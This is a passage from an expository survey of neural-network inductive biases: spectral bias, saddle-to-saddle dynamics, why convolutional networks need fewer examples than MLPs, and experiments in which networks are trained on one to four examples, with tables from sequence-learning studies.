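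Without constants, the MLP can't learn parity. A ReLU unit outputs half its weighted sum plus half the sum's absolute value. Reversing the sign of every bit leaves the absolute values unchanged, so only the linear part of the network's output changes sign. Parity of three bits also changes sign, so the linear part would have to produce it alone, which it can't because parity isn't linear. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) similarly proves that, for continuous inputs, two-layer networks without constants can't represent functions of odd frequency, except linear ones. Adding constants lets them learn odd frequencies about as fast as even ones. In these networks, the time to learn a frequency k grows as k², so frequency 10 takes about 100 times as long as frequency 1.

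The activation function also changes the rates. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that shallow ReLU and tanh networks learned low frequencies first, but networks with a "hat" activation, which rises to a peak and falls back to zero, did not. In the ReLU networks, the bias toward low frequencies grew as the width increased from 500 to 8,000 units.

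### When the kernel changes

The exponential formula holds only while K stays nearly fixed. Theorists call this the *lazy regime*, and very wide networks reach it when their starting weights have a suitable scale. In the *rich regime*, the hidden units change substantially and K changes with them. A component that was slow at first can then become fast, because the network has learned units that help compute it. Morwani and colleagues consider the rich regime more relevant to how networks perform in practice.

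The two regimes can be hard to tell apart from accuracy alone. In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later, and one explanation is that it switches from the lazy regime to the rich one. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Two Speeds of Learning*, using MLPs and Transformers on three algorithmic tasks, including the parity of 3 bits among 40. To separate the last layer from the rest of the network, they measured how well a freshly fitted last layer could perform on the internal representation. The representation improved slowly from early in training, while the actual last layer adapted faster and favoured the training examples. The hidden units were therefore already changing while test accuracy was flat, and a fixed kernel could not describe this change, which eventually allowed the network to generalise.

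### What networks learn early

Most of the experiments that established a learning order date from 2018 and 2019. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained networks to fit a sum of sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1. The networks fitted low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. Those amplitudes made the high frequencies contribute far more to the loss, so the size of the error does not explain the order.

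Nakkiran, Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) found that a linear classifier accounts for most of what a network learns early in training. In their account, the network retains this linear model even at convergence, so later training would add complicated corrections to the simple function without replacing it.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, studied order in a different sense. For a class of images, first-order statistics describe each pixel separately, such as its average, and second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together. They trained convolutional networks and vision Transformers on ordinary images, then tested copies saved during training on altered images. In one test, they edited images of one class so that their averages and covariances matched those of another class, and counted that second class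 as the correct answer. Accuracy for one family of convolutional networks peaked at over 40% after 1,024 training steps. With ten classes, a network that still recognised the original object would have scored well below 10%.

They also generated random images that matched only a class's low-order statistics. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images that matched only first-order statistics than on images that also matched second-order statistics. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial images had often fallen below chance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that networks retain their early linear model, because a network could keep agreeing with a linear classifier on real photographs while also using finer features that random images lack or combine in misleading ways.

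The order was similar for text. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, on random text that matched either the frequencies of single tokens or those of adjacent pairs. Loss reached its first minimum on the single-token text before it did on the pair text, both within the first 256 steps. Loss then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer the statistics from earlier tokens in the same sequence.

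Convolutional networks and Transformers followed the same broad pattern, and model size had very little effect on the image results. This shared order helps explain why different architectures generalise, but it is of little use for distinguishing between them.

### Learning one unit at a time

Outside the lazy regime, when the starting weights are small, the loss often stays flat for a long time, drops quickly, and then flattens again. The flat stretches can occur near *saddles*, points where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows why successive saddles can correspond to increasingly complicated functions.

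A network with many hidden units can compute the best function available to a network with one, either by giving its units proportional weights or by leaving all but one at zero. At suitable settings of this kind, the wider network's gradient is zero, and these points are usually saddles. Settings where several units act as one also tend to persist during training. For example, two units with equal weights receive equal gradients and stay equal. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one until training reaches a saddle, and then begin to use one or a few more effective units.

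Zhang and colleagues measure a function's simplicity by the smallest number of units an architecture needs to compute it. A unit is a hidden neuron in an MLP, a kernel (a shared set of weights) in a convolutional network, or an attention head in a self-attention model. These counts aren't directly comparable across architectures, because a function that needs one attention head may need many hidden neurons.

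Units come into use gradually for two reasons. In a two-layer linear network, small weights grow exponentially, and the data gives a head start to the direction where inputs and outputs are most strongly correlated. If the weights start at about 0.001 and the correlation in the second direction is half as strong, the second component is still only about 0.03 when the first reaches about 1. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, growth depends on the square of the weights, so the starting values matter more. Under the simplest such rule, dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at t = 99, when a unit that started at 0.009 has reached only 0.08.

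The two mechanisms make different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding units barely changed the learning curve of linear MLPs, but it shortened the flat stretches in linear self-attention because the largest starting values were closer together. Making all the correlations equally strong removed the intermediate flat stretches from linear MLPs but not from linear self-attention.

Large random starting weights generally prevent these stages, and tanh networks probably don't have them in general. A linear network with a single output has none either, because one unit can compute anything the whole network can. The detailed analysis covers two-layer linear and quadratic networks, with simulations for ReLU and deeper ones. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result about the first saddle in deep ReLU networks. Along the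 best direction of escape, the weights of layer ℓ have one dominant component, which is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, or at least twice as large at layer 16.

### Why convolutional networks can need fewer examples

A wide enough MLP can compute anything a convolutional network can, by setting unneeded weights to zero and giving others equal values. Expressive power therefore can't explain why convolutional networks often learn image tasks from fewer examples than MLPs. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves that the architecture and training algorithm together can explain the difference.

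Suppose we treat each input as a point in space and apply the same rotation to every input in the training and test sets. If we also rotate the weights of every first-layer unit in an MLP, the weighted sums stay the same, and so does everything computed from them. The gradient steps rotate in the same way, and Gaussian starting weights are equally likely in any orientation, so training with SGD on the rotated data gives the same distribution of predictions as training on the original data. The MLP therefore cannot exploit anything that a rotation destroys, such as which pixels are neighbours.

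A small example shows how the rotation symmetry can make the MLP less accurate. Each input has d entries, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. Because of the symmetry, the MLP's prediction for a new input depends on the training inputs only through their inner products with it. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of new inputs have an inner product of zero with every training input. The MLP's predictions for those inputs can't depend on the sign, so on average it gets half of them wrong, which is at least a quarter of all new inputs.

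The main theorem uses inputs of 2d numbers drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The label is

sign(x₁² + … + x_d² − x_{d+1}² − … − x_{2d}²),

so it tells which half of the input has the larger sum of squares. To get the error below a certain fixed level, an MLP of any depth or width needs Ω(d²) examples, meaning that the number grows at least as fast as d². A two-layer convolutional network can reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ from

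O((1/ε)(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)))

examples, which doesn't depend on d.

The lower bound comes from counting rotated versions of the task. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so an MLP that learns this rule must learn every rotated version equally well. The number of meaningfully different versions grows exponentially in d². Each label provides at most one bit, so identifying the right version takes on the order of d² labels.

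The convolutional network has a large advantage in this theorem because it can pool its input over the two halves that define the label, which leaves it only a few numbers to learn. Li and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on a similar task with 32 × 32 colour images, labelled by which of two colour channels had the larger norm. Convolutional networks with 10 hidden channels consistently did better than MLPs with thousands of hidden units, on both random noise and photographs. This suggests that the advantage doesn't require the exact construction in the proof, though the label still suited convolution.

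The optimiser also matters, because the rotation argument covers SGD, with or without momentum, but not adaptive optimisers such as Adam. An MLP trained with Adam is still unaffected by reordering the input entries, and Li and colleagues use this to prove a weaker bound. Their task is to tell two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels with a gap between them in a row of pixels. When the row has 1,000 pixels, the MLP needs at least 100 examples to reach an expected error of a quarter. With nine examples, any two-layer convolutional network that fits them classifies every input correctly with 99% probability.

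The rotation argument also implies that an MLP trained with SGD on Gaussian inputs has no special bias toward functions of few coordinates (sparse functions), although it may be biased toward functions of few directions. The sign of one coordinate is exactly as hard for it to learn as the sign of an equally weighted sum of all the coordinates, because a rotation turns one task into the other.

### A theorem about one hidden layer

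Morwani and colleagues prove a preference of that second kind. In the data they consider, one coordinate separates the two classes with a single threshold, and at least one other coordinate also separates them perfectly, but only with a nonlinear rule. They show that the trained network uses only the first coordinate, however many others there are. The result still holds if the data is rotated.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

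- The coordinates are independent of one another within each class.
- On the linear coordinate, the classes begin at −γ and +γ, with γ at least 1. On every other coordinate, the possible values include 0 for one class and both −1 and +1 for the other.
- The densities and the range of values are bounded.
- The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units and starts in the rich regime.
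- Training uses infinitely small steps on the cross-entropy loss, a standard loss for classification. It also has to converge and meet some further technical conditions.

Under these conditions, an earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach (2020) implies that training converges to the network with the largest *margin* among those whose weights have the same overall size. The margin is the network's smallest output in favour of the correct class over all the data. Morwani and colleagues show that the largest-margin network behaves as if it had two hidden units, both of which use only the linear coordinate.

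The linear coordinate also has the widest gap between the classes, at least 2 compared with at most 1 on any other coordinate. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the earlier experiment in which networks chose a single threshold even when its gap was narrower than the alternative's. For the lazy regime, Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result only for one data set with many coordinates and γ of at least 7.

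They also looked for this pattern in real images by training a network with 100 hidden units on features from a large pretrained image network. For a two-class set of photographs, they found a single direction in the features that nearly determined the network's answer. When they combined one image's value along that direction with the rest of another image's features, the network gave the first image's label 89.9% of the time, compared with an accuracy of 93.1% on unaltered features. The remaining directions still contained enough information to train another accurate network. But because the features came from a pretrained network, a single direction in them could be a very complicated function of the pixels.

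### Predictions for a task with few labels

The kernel account gives an exact prediction for the three-bit task with four labels. Copying and parity agree on all four labelled strings, so each training step increases both, in proportion to their rates. For the wide ReLU MLP with constants, starting from an output of zero, training ends at

f(x) = 0.935 x₁ + 0.065 x₁x₂x₃.

On the four probe inputs, where the two rules disagree, the MLP's output has magnitude 0.87 and the sign given by copying the first bit, so it would follow the copying rule on all four. An architecture with a higher rate for parity would fit the same labels but give the opposite answer on all four probes. The rates determine both the order of learning and the answers on unlabelled inputs.

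The saddle-to-saddle account suggests the same answer for a different reason. A ReLU network can copy a bit with one hidden unit, while the parity construction given earlier uses three. If training from small weights finds the one-unit solution first, no error remains and training stops there.

Both predictions assume that the simple rule fits every label. If it gets some labels wrong, more data can justify a more complicated rule under the two-part code described earlier. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. Comparing two architectures at a single training-set size could therefore test one before it switches features and the other after.

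The theorems about particular tasks are less informative about probe inputs. The bound by Li and colleagues gives a minimum number of examples, but it doesn't specify which wrong function an MLP learns from fewer. The theorem by Morwani and colleagues concerns training on the entire data distribution, and its independence assumption fails in the three-bit task because the second and third bits always agree in the labelled strings.

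Most of these theories also assume that training takes infinitely small steps. Das and colleagues argue that real steps gradually erase the influence of the starting weights. For plain SGD, they estimate that this effect grows with the sum of each step's squared learning rate, divided by the batch size. Doubling the learning rate would therefore quadruple the effect per step. At the same low learning rate, switching to Adam cut the earlier 26.5-point difference between starting scales to 4.3 points. A theory that leaves out the optimiser would not predict this change, which could easily be larger than the difference between two architectures.

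Standard Transformers are harder still, because they combine attention, MLP layers and skip connections. Zhang, Saxe and Latham leave open which of these parts a Transformer would expand as it learns more complicated functions. Until we know, we cannot predict by counting units whether a Transformer or an MLP will learn the simpler rule on a given small task.

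## Networks trained on one to four examples

When a network is trained to reproduce a single image, that image leaves nearly everything about the function it should learn undecided. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) ran this experiment with MLPs and convolutional networks in *Identity Crisis*. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) adapted it to sequences of symbols in *What They Do When in Doubt* and added LSTMs and Transformers.

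### Reproducing one image

The training input was a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a 28 × 28 greyscale image, and the target output was the same image. Infinitely many functions fit this example, including the *identity function*, which returns whatever image it receives, and the constant function that returns the 7 for every input. Zhang and colleagues call learning the identity function *generalisation* and learning the constant function *memorisation*.

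They made sure that every network could represent the identity function. An MLP with ReLU units, for instance, can keep the positive and negative parts of each pixel in separate units and subtract them at the end. The MLPs had 2,048 units per hidden layer, and the convolutional networks had 5 × 5 filters and 128 channels. A filter is a small set of shared weights, and a channel is one filter's output across the whole image. They trained the networks using SGD with momentum for two million steps.

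The probe inputs were other digits, blends of two digits, pictures of clothing, geometric patterns and random noise. To score the outputs as well as view them, the experimenters generated noise images with a chosen correlation to the 7, from 0 to 1. They then measured how strongly each output correlated with its input and with the 7.

The measures of simplicity described earlier rank the constant function and the identity differently. The constant function has the lowest possible sensitivity, since no change to the input affects the output. But a program for it has to store a picture of a 7, which makes it longer than a program for the identity. The claim that networks prefer simple functions therefore doesn't predict which of the two a network will learn.

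### One fully connected layer

A one-layer MLP with no activation function multiplies the input x by a table of weights W, so f(x) = Wx. Write x̂ for the training image and R for the random starting weights. The loss is half the squared length of Wx̂ − x̂, and its gradient is

(Wx̂ − x̂) x̂ᵀ.

Every row of this gradient is a multiple of x̂, so each training step adds some multiple of x̂ to each row of W. After any number of steps,

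W = R + u x̂ᵀ,

where the vector u collects the effect of all the steps. Training ends when Wx̂ = x̂, which requires u = (x̂ − Rx̂) / |x̂|².

Any test input x is the sum of a part Π∥(x) that is a multiple of x̂ and a part Π⊥(x) at right angles to it. The trained network reproduces x̂, so by linearity it also reproduces Π∥(x). The term u x̂ᵀ gives zero for Π⊥(x), which leaves only the starting weights to act on that part:

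f(x) = Π∥(x) + RΠ⊥(x).

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the training input is (1, 0), the test input is (3, 4), and the second column of R is (0.5, −0.25). Training replaces the first column of R with (1, 0) and leaves the second unchanged. The network then reproduces the (3, 0) part of the test input and maps the (0, 4) part to 4 × (0.5, −0.25) = (2, −1), so its output is (5, −1). The identity function would output (3, 4), and the constant function would output (1, 0).

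If R were zero, the output would be (3, 0), the projection of the test input onto the training example. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018), Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for one-layer networks with common activation functions, if the weights start at zero. They also note that large random starting weights add noise to the result.

Training on the 28 × 28 image fixes the network's behaviour in one direction out of 784. When the one-layer network was given a blend of the 7 and another digit, it returned a mixture of the 7 and noise. It returned what looked like pure noise for an image unlike the 7, so it had learned neither of the two functions.

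### Deeper fully connected networks

Part of this argument still applies to deeper MLPs. Each gradient step changes the first layer's weights only along x̂, so an input orthogonal to x̂ produces the same first-layer values after training as before. If the later layers stay frozen, the output for that input is random. If they train too, they learn to turn the first-layer values for x̂ into a 7, and they may do the same for other inputs. When Zhang and colleagues tested this with two-layer networks, training only the first layer gave speckled noise on new images, while training both layers pushed the output toward the 7. An MLP with nine hidden layers returned a clear 7 for every probe.

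Deep *linear* MLPs, which have no activation functions, also moved toward the 7. They can compute only the functions that a one-layer network can, so the change must come from training. A linear network can't return the same 7 for every input, because doubling its input doubles its output, but it can return some multiple of the 7. The product of its weight tables then has rank one, meaning that all outputs lie along a single direction. *Implicit Greedy Rank Learning in Autoencoders via Overparameterized Linear Networks* (Susskind, 2021) summarises earlier findings that gradient descent favours low-rank solutions when it trains a product of several weight tables, and does so more strongly with greater depth.

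Depth affected the behavior of these linear networks more than size did. A network with three hidden layers of 784 units (2.5 million weights) behaved less like the one-layer network than did a network with a single hidden layer of 2,048 units (3.2 million weights).

When Zhang and colleagues used residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, MLPs became strongly biased toward the identity, although the noise in their outputs still grew with depth. An MLP with these connections passes the image through unchanged if its weights are zero, so its wiring clearly favours the identity.

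### Why convolution helps

A one-layer convolutional network with a single 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights. It applies them at all 784 positions of the image, and at each position the weighted sum of the 25 pixels in the patch must equal the centre pixel. This gives 784 equations. If the patches vary enough to span all 25 dimensions, only one filter satisfies every equation. It has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, and it copies any image exactly. The one-layer MLP also gets 784 equations from the image, but it has 614,656 weights.

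Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the mean squared error of a one-layer convolutional network:

MSE ≤ Õ( m(m/C − r) / C ).

Here m is the number of weights, C is the number of colour channels, r is the number of independent directions among the image's patches, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. For a grey image and a 5 × 5 filter, m = 25 and C = 1, so the bound falls to zero when r reaches 25. A 4 × 4 image has 16 patches, which would leave at least nine directions of the filter at their random starting values. Larger filters need more varied patches, and blank margins around the image don't help.

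This explanation depends on the target as well as the architecture. The identity applies the same local rule at every position, which a shared filter can express. The result therefore doesn't show that convolutional networks generalise better from one example on other targets.

### What depth does to a convolutional network

The theorem covers networks with one layer. In the experiments, convolutional networks with up to five layers learned the identity function fairly accurately, with a few errors at the image borders. The paper's abstract puts the limit at ten layers, so the limit presumably depends on how accurate the copy has to be. Networks of intermediate depth returned outlines of the input, like edge detectors, and their outputs correlated well with neither the identity nor the constant function. The 20-layer network returned the 7 for every input.

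Weights that copy the input exist at every depth, even with only two channels per layer, so the failure of deep networks must come from training. Zhang and colleagues fed MNIST digits through trained and untrained networks and tested how well a simple classifier could recognise the digits from each layer's values. The classifier predicted a digit's class by averaging the labels of other digits, weighted by how similar their values were. In an untrained 20-layer network, the random filters blurred the image so much that the values were useless to the classifier after the sixth layer. Training a moderately deep network restored some information about the digit in the later layers. In the 20-layer network, training improved the lower layers only slightly, and the upper layers learned to produce a 7 without using the input.

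Vanishing gradients, which leave the lower layers of a deep network almost untrained, explain only part of the bias toward the constant function. The lower layers of deeper networks changed less, but still visibly. In MLPs, the bias appeared with only three hidden layers, where the lower layers still changed substantially.

Returning a 7 for every input is difficult for a convolutional network, because its shared filters have no direct information about position. The deep networks appear to have solved this by using the border. Convolution pads the edge of the image with zeros, which makes the border distinguishable from the interior, and the pattern grew inward from there over many layers. When the experimenters enlarged or shrank the input, the shape of the 7 changed smoothly with the positions of the corners. Feeding probe images straight into the upper ten layers still produced the beginnings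 of a 7. The networks thus learned an elaborate construction even though the same architecture allowed a much shorter solution.

Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues give a related reason why depth matters. They prove that a linear convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters needs at least s − 1 layers to memorise arbitrary s × s images, however many filters it has. With fewer layers, some output pixels can't depend on some input pixels. A 28 × 28 image therefore needs at least 27 layers. A 5 × 5 filter reaches twice as far, so the same argument would require 14. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the constant function began to appear at about 15 layers. The match may be a coincidence, since the proof covers linear networks and gives only a minimum.

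### Image size, filters and training settings

Shrinking the training image made the constant function more likely at a given depth. Zhang and colleagues, who used resized copies of the same image, attribute this to the smaller number of equations. But larger images also need deeper networks to memorise them, which would produce the same effect, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

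Larger filters blurred the outputs of five-layer networks. With 57 × 57 filters, which cover the whole image from any position, these networks were strongly biased toward the constant function.

The number of channels also mattered in five-layer networks. With three channels and only 825 weights, the network reproduced the training image correctly but often lost the centre of new images. With 1,024 channels and nearly 79 million weights, it copied new images well, the opposite of what a simple count of weights would suggest. Zhang and colleagues suspect that three random filters per layer are too few to average out unlucky initial values. In 20-layer networks, extra channels made little difference, and the output was still a 7.

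Zhang and colleagues found that every common initialisation scheme they tried led shallow networks toward the identity, though Kaiming initialisation produced heavy artefacts. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* reports a stronger effect in a different setup, where changing only the scale of initialisation moved networks from good generalisation to complete memorisation. Zhang and colleagues also compared SGD at three learning rates with Adam and three other adaptive methods. All of them fitted the training image of a 7, but their outputs on other images differed drastically. The paper gives sample outputs without scores for this comparison, so it shows that the optimiser matters but not whether it matters as much as depth.

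The main pattern held in several checks. Two further runs gave very similar results, as did training on a 3 or a 0 instead of the 7. The change from the identity function to a constant function as networks got deeper also appeared when they were trained on a colour photograph of a dog or an aeroplane.

### From one digit to 60,000

A constant function cannot fit two or three different training images. Networks that had returned the 7 for every input now reproduced each training image correctly but returned mixtures of them for new inputs. With all 60,000 MNIST training digits, even the deepest convolutional network, with 24 layers, learned the identity function and also copied images that looked nothing like digits.

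The MLPs improved much less. They copied new digits and blends of digits well, but still returned meaningless outputs for other patterns. The one-layer case shows how this can happen even with 60,000 training digits. The digits don't span all 784 dimensions, so the training problem still has infinitely many solutions. In the directions they don't span, the formula above still applies, and the output depends on the starting weights.

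The difference between MLPs and shallow convolutional networks in the single-example experiment persisted with 60,000 examples, but the difference between shallow and deep convolutional networks disappeared, so the single-example experiment was misleading about the second. The experiments jump from three examples to 60,000, so we don't know how many examples it takes for that difference to disappear. A standard test on new digits would have missed even the difference that persisted, because all the networks do well on those.

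### Copying and storing at the same time

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, object to treating the identity as generalisation, because computing it requires no training. They suggest testing instead whether a network can restore a damaged training image. A network that has stored its training images can do this, while one that computes the identity returns the damaged image unchanged.

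They also show that a network can look like the identity function and still have stored its training data. They repeatedly feed the network's output back in as its next input. A training image is an *attractor* if inputs close enough to it converge to it when this is done. Suppose that near a training image x̂ the network computes x̂ + 0.95(x − x̂). One pass moves an input only 5% of the way to x̂, which is hard to see, but after 100 passes 0.6% of the original distance remains.

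One of their MLPs stored 2,000 MNIST digits in this way. A single pass could appear to copy a new digit, but repeated passes ended at a training digit. They also found attractors in convolutional and recurrent networks, across several optimisers and initialisation schemes. Zhang and colleagues compared the input with the output of a single pass, so they could have classified a network as copying when it had also memorised. A one-layer convolutional network whose filter is fully determined is an exception, because it computes the identity exactly.

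### Four ambiguous sequence tasks

Kharitonov and Chaabouni used networks with an encoder that reads the input sequence and a decoder that produces the output one symbol at a time. They compared an LSTM without attention, an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network and a Transformer. The convolutional network and the Transformer also received codes for the position of each symbol. In the main experiments, each encoder and decoder had a single layer.

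In each task, the training data fit at least two rules.

| Task | Training data | Example of a probe | Answers under the candidate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | 10 a's → 10 b's | 12 a's | Count: 12 b's. Memorise: 10 b's |
| Add or multiply | 10 a's → 20 b's | 12 a's | Add ten: 22 b's. Double: 24 b's. Memorise: 20 b's |
| Hierarchical or linear | aaaabaaaa → b, and three similar examples | aabaa | Middle symbol: b. Fifth symbol: a |
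| Compose or memorise | 40 symbols, each with its own translation, and some of them preceded by "thrice" | "thrice" before a symbol that never had it in training | Compose: translation three times. Memorise: translation once |

The first two tasks have one training example and the third has four. The last has between 46 and 76, depending on whether the experimenters included 6, 24 or 36 examples with "thrice". They also varied the length of the single example in the first two tasks. Probes were up to ten symbols shorter or longer than the example in the counting task, and up to three in the adding task.

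They trained each learner 100 times with different random seeds, using the Adam optimiser and a dropout rate of 0.5. *Dropout* at this rate sets a random half of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. The simpler of the two scores is the *fraction of perfect agreement*, the share of the 100 runs that follow a rule on every probe without a single wrong symbol. If no run follows any candidate rule perfectly, this score can't show which rule the runs came closest to.

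### Measuring a preference by code length

The other score is a description length, which Kharitonov and Chaabouni compute with an *online code*. Imagine a sender who knows all the inputs and outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. Both have identical copies of the untrained network and agree on the random seed and the training procedure. The sender first transmits the outputs of the training set, and both train their copies on them. The sender then encodes the next output using the network's own predictions. An output to which the network gives probability p costs −log p, measured in *nats* if the logarithm is natural. Both sides add that output to the training data, retrain from the same starting weights, and go on to the next one. The total is

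L = −Σₜ log pₜ₋₁(yₜ | xₜ) + c,

where pₜ₋₁ is the prediction of the network trained on everything sent before step t, and c is the cost of the original training outputs. That cost is the same for every rule, so the experimenters subtract it.

To compare two rules, they fill in the outputs for the probe inputs according to each rule and calculate L for both. For example, suppose the network is trained on 10 a's and 10 b's, and the only probes are 11 a's and 12 a's. If the trained network gives the counting answer, 11 b's, a probability of 0.01, that answer adds 4.61 nats to L. If the network is then retrained with that answer included and gives 12 b's a probability of 0.5, that adds another 0.69, so L for the counting rule is 5.30 nats. If the memorised answer has a probability of 0.8 on the first probe and 0.9 on the second, L for the memorising rule is 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33 nats. The memorising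 rule has the lower L, so by this measure the network is biased toward memorising.

Unlike the two-part code described earlier, this code has no separate part that states the rule. A rule gets a low L if the network already follows it or learns it after seeing a few more outputs, so L combines two different properties. For example, a network that never counts after one example could still get a low L for counting if it learned to count from the second example.

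Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that learners tend to follow the rule with the shorter description, which fits a general preference for simplicity. But the match between the rule a network follows and the shorter description is partly built in, because L is calculated from the network's own predictions, and a network that follows a rule gives that rule's answers high probability. The Lempel-Ziv score used for random networks avoids this problem.

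### Memorising, counting and multiplying

The convolutional network and the Transformer memorised. In the counting task, at least 90% of their runs returned the training output for every probe, whatever the length of the training example. In the adding task, all of their runs did.

The LSTMs changed their answer as the example grew. In the counting task, an asterisk marks the rule with the significantly shorter description.

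| Learner | Length of the example | Runs that count (%) | Runs that memorise (%) | Nats for counting | Nats for memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 10 | 0 | 0 | 88.27 | 48.67* |
| | 20 | 7 | 0 | 2.49* | 55.67 |
| | 30 | 97 | 0 | 0.01* | 72.67 |
| | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0.01* | 97.51 |
| LSTM with attention | 10 | 0 | 20 | 98.12 | 8.46* |
| | 20 | 70 | 16 | 5.73* | 49.33 |
| | 30 | 96 | 2 | 1.14* | 83.48 |
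| | 40 | 99 | 0 | 7.84* | 121.48 |

At length 20, only 7% of runs of the LSTM without attention counted perfectly, but the description lengths strongly favoured counting, so it is useful to have both scores. At length 10, the same LSTM followed neither rule perfectly in any run. Its description length still favours memorising, but only because memorising fits its behaviour less poorly than counting does.

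In the adding task, the LSTMs moved from one arithmetic rule to another. The table gives the percentage of runs that followed each rule perfectly.

| Length of the example | Without attention: add / double / memorise | With attention: add / double / memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 97 |
| 10 | 95 / 1 / 0 | 40 / 28 / 18 |
| 15 | 7 / 65 / 0 | 15 / 83 / 0 |
| 20 | 0 / 94 / 0 | 0 / 98 / 0 |

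An experimenter who tried only length 10 would conclude that the LSTM without attention adds, and one who tried only length 20 would conclude that it multiplies. Both would have consistent results from 100 runs. Repeating a run with new seeds measures how much the result varies with the seed, but not how much it depends on an arbitrary choice in the task, such as length.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that LSTMs switch to multiplication to avoid adding large numbers. They don't explain how an architecture produces a particular bias. Position codes are one plausible reason the other two learners behave differently. A decoder with position codes can fit the single example by learning to stop at a fixed position, which amounts to memorising. An LSTM has no position codes, so it has to track length in its memory, where the length of the input can influence when it stops. The experiments didn't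 test this explanation, which could be done by removing the codes, for instance.

### Nested patterns and composition

On the four nested examples, all runs of the convolutional network chose the fifth symbol. No run of any other learner did so consistently. The middle symbol was chosen every time in 69% of Transformer runs, 30% of runs of the LSTM with attention and 5% of runs of the LSTM without it. For both LSTMs, however, the middle symbol had the shorter description length, at 26.32 nats against 57.20 with attention and 31.04 against 61.84 without.

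In the main experiment on the composition task, only the convolutional network had runs that composed perfectly. The share of these runs rose from none with 6 "thrice" examples to 13% with 24 and 75% with 36. With 6 examples, memorising had the shorter description length even for this network, at 29.66 nats against 131.63 for composing. The LSTM with attention slightly favoured composing at 36 examples, and the Transformer favoured memorising throughout. The paper's tables give conflicting figures for the share of Transformer runs that memorised perfectly with 36 examples, 82% in one place and none in others. They give the same description lengths, 6.36 nats for memorising and 147.83 for composing.

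When trained on one example, the shallow convolutional networks in *Identity Crisis* learned to copy any image, while those in the other paper, which were trained on sequences, always returned the same output. The sequence networks had position codes, attention, and separate encoders and decoders, and their target was a length rather than a value at each position. A bias found in one convolutional network on one task therefore can't be assumed to hold for other convolutional networks or tasks.

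### Checks on size, dropout and optimiser

Kharitonov and Chaabouni repeated the tasks with 20 seeds per setting while varying the number of layers, the width of the hidden layers and the size of the *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents each symbol. They counted three reversals of preference in 136 settings. In one, the LSTM without attention switched from doubling to adding when its hidden layers shrank from 512 units to 128. In another, the Transformer switched from memorising to composing when its embedding grew from 16 numbers to 256.

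That count leaves out preferences that weakened or vanished, so it makes the results look more stable than they are. With ten layers instead of one, the share of LSTMs without attention that counted fell from 100% to 6%, while 47% memorised. With an embedding of 64 numbers instead of 16, the share of these LSTMs that composed perfectly rose from zero to 95%. The checks also used only the longest training examples, 40 symbols for counting and 20 for adding, where the LSTMs' arithmetic preferences were strongest. It is unknown whether a larger LSTM switches from memorising to counting at the same example length.

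Dropout had a greater effect on the LSTMs than most changes in size. These are the results of the counting task with 40 symbols:

| Dropout rate | LSTM without attention: count / memorise (%) | LSTM with attention: count / memorise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 20 | 32 / 68 |
| 0.2 | 95 / 0 | 95 / 5 |
| 0.5 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 |

Without dropout, the main result, that LSTMs learn to count from one example, disappeared for one version of the LSTM and held in a third of runs for the other. The convolutional network and the Transformer favoured memorising at every dropout rate, so the architectures still differed without dropout, but much less. On the nested task, the Transformer consistently chose the middle symbol in 5% of runs without dropout, 100% at a rate of 0.2 and 69% at 0.5. Kharitonov and Chaabouni think low dropout explains why an earlier study of English-like grammar found LSTMs generalising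 linearly.

The check on the optimiser was less informative, because most learners failed to fit even the training examples when trained with SGD instead of Adam. The convolutional network and the Transformer did fit them in the two arithmetic tasks, and memorised as before. A Transformer variant close to the decoder-only design of language models behaved much like the standard Transformer, memorising in all runs of both arithmetic tasks and choosing the middle symbol in all runs of the nested task.

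### Rules that the experimenter did not list

Both scores compare only the rules the experimenter has written down. An extra experiment on multiplication by three shows how much this can matter. The training example mapped l a's to 3l b's, and the probes had m a's. Kharitonov and Chaabouni listed four rules for the number of b's in the output: 3l (memorising), 2l + m, l + 2m, and 3m.

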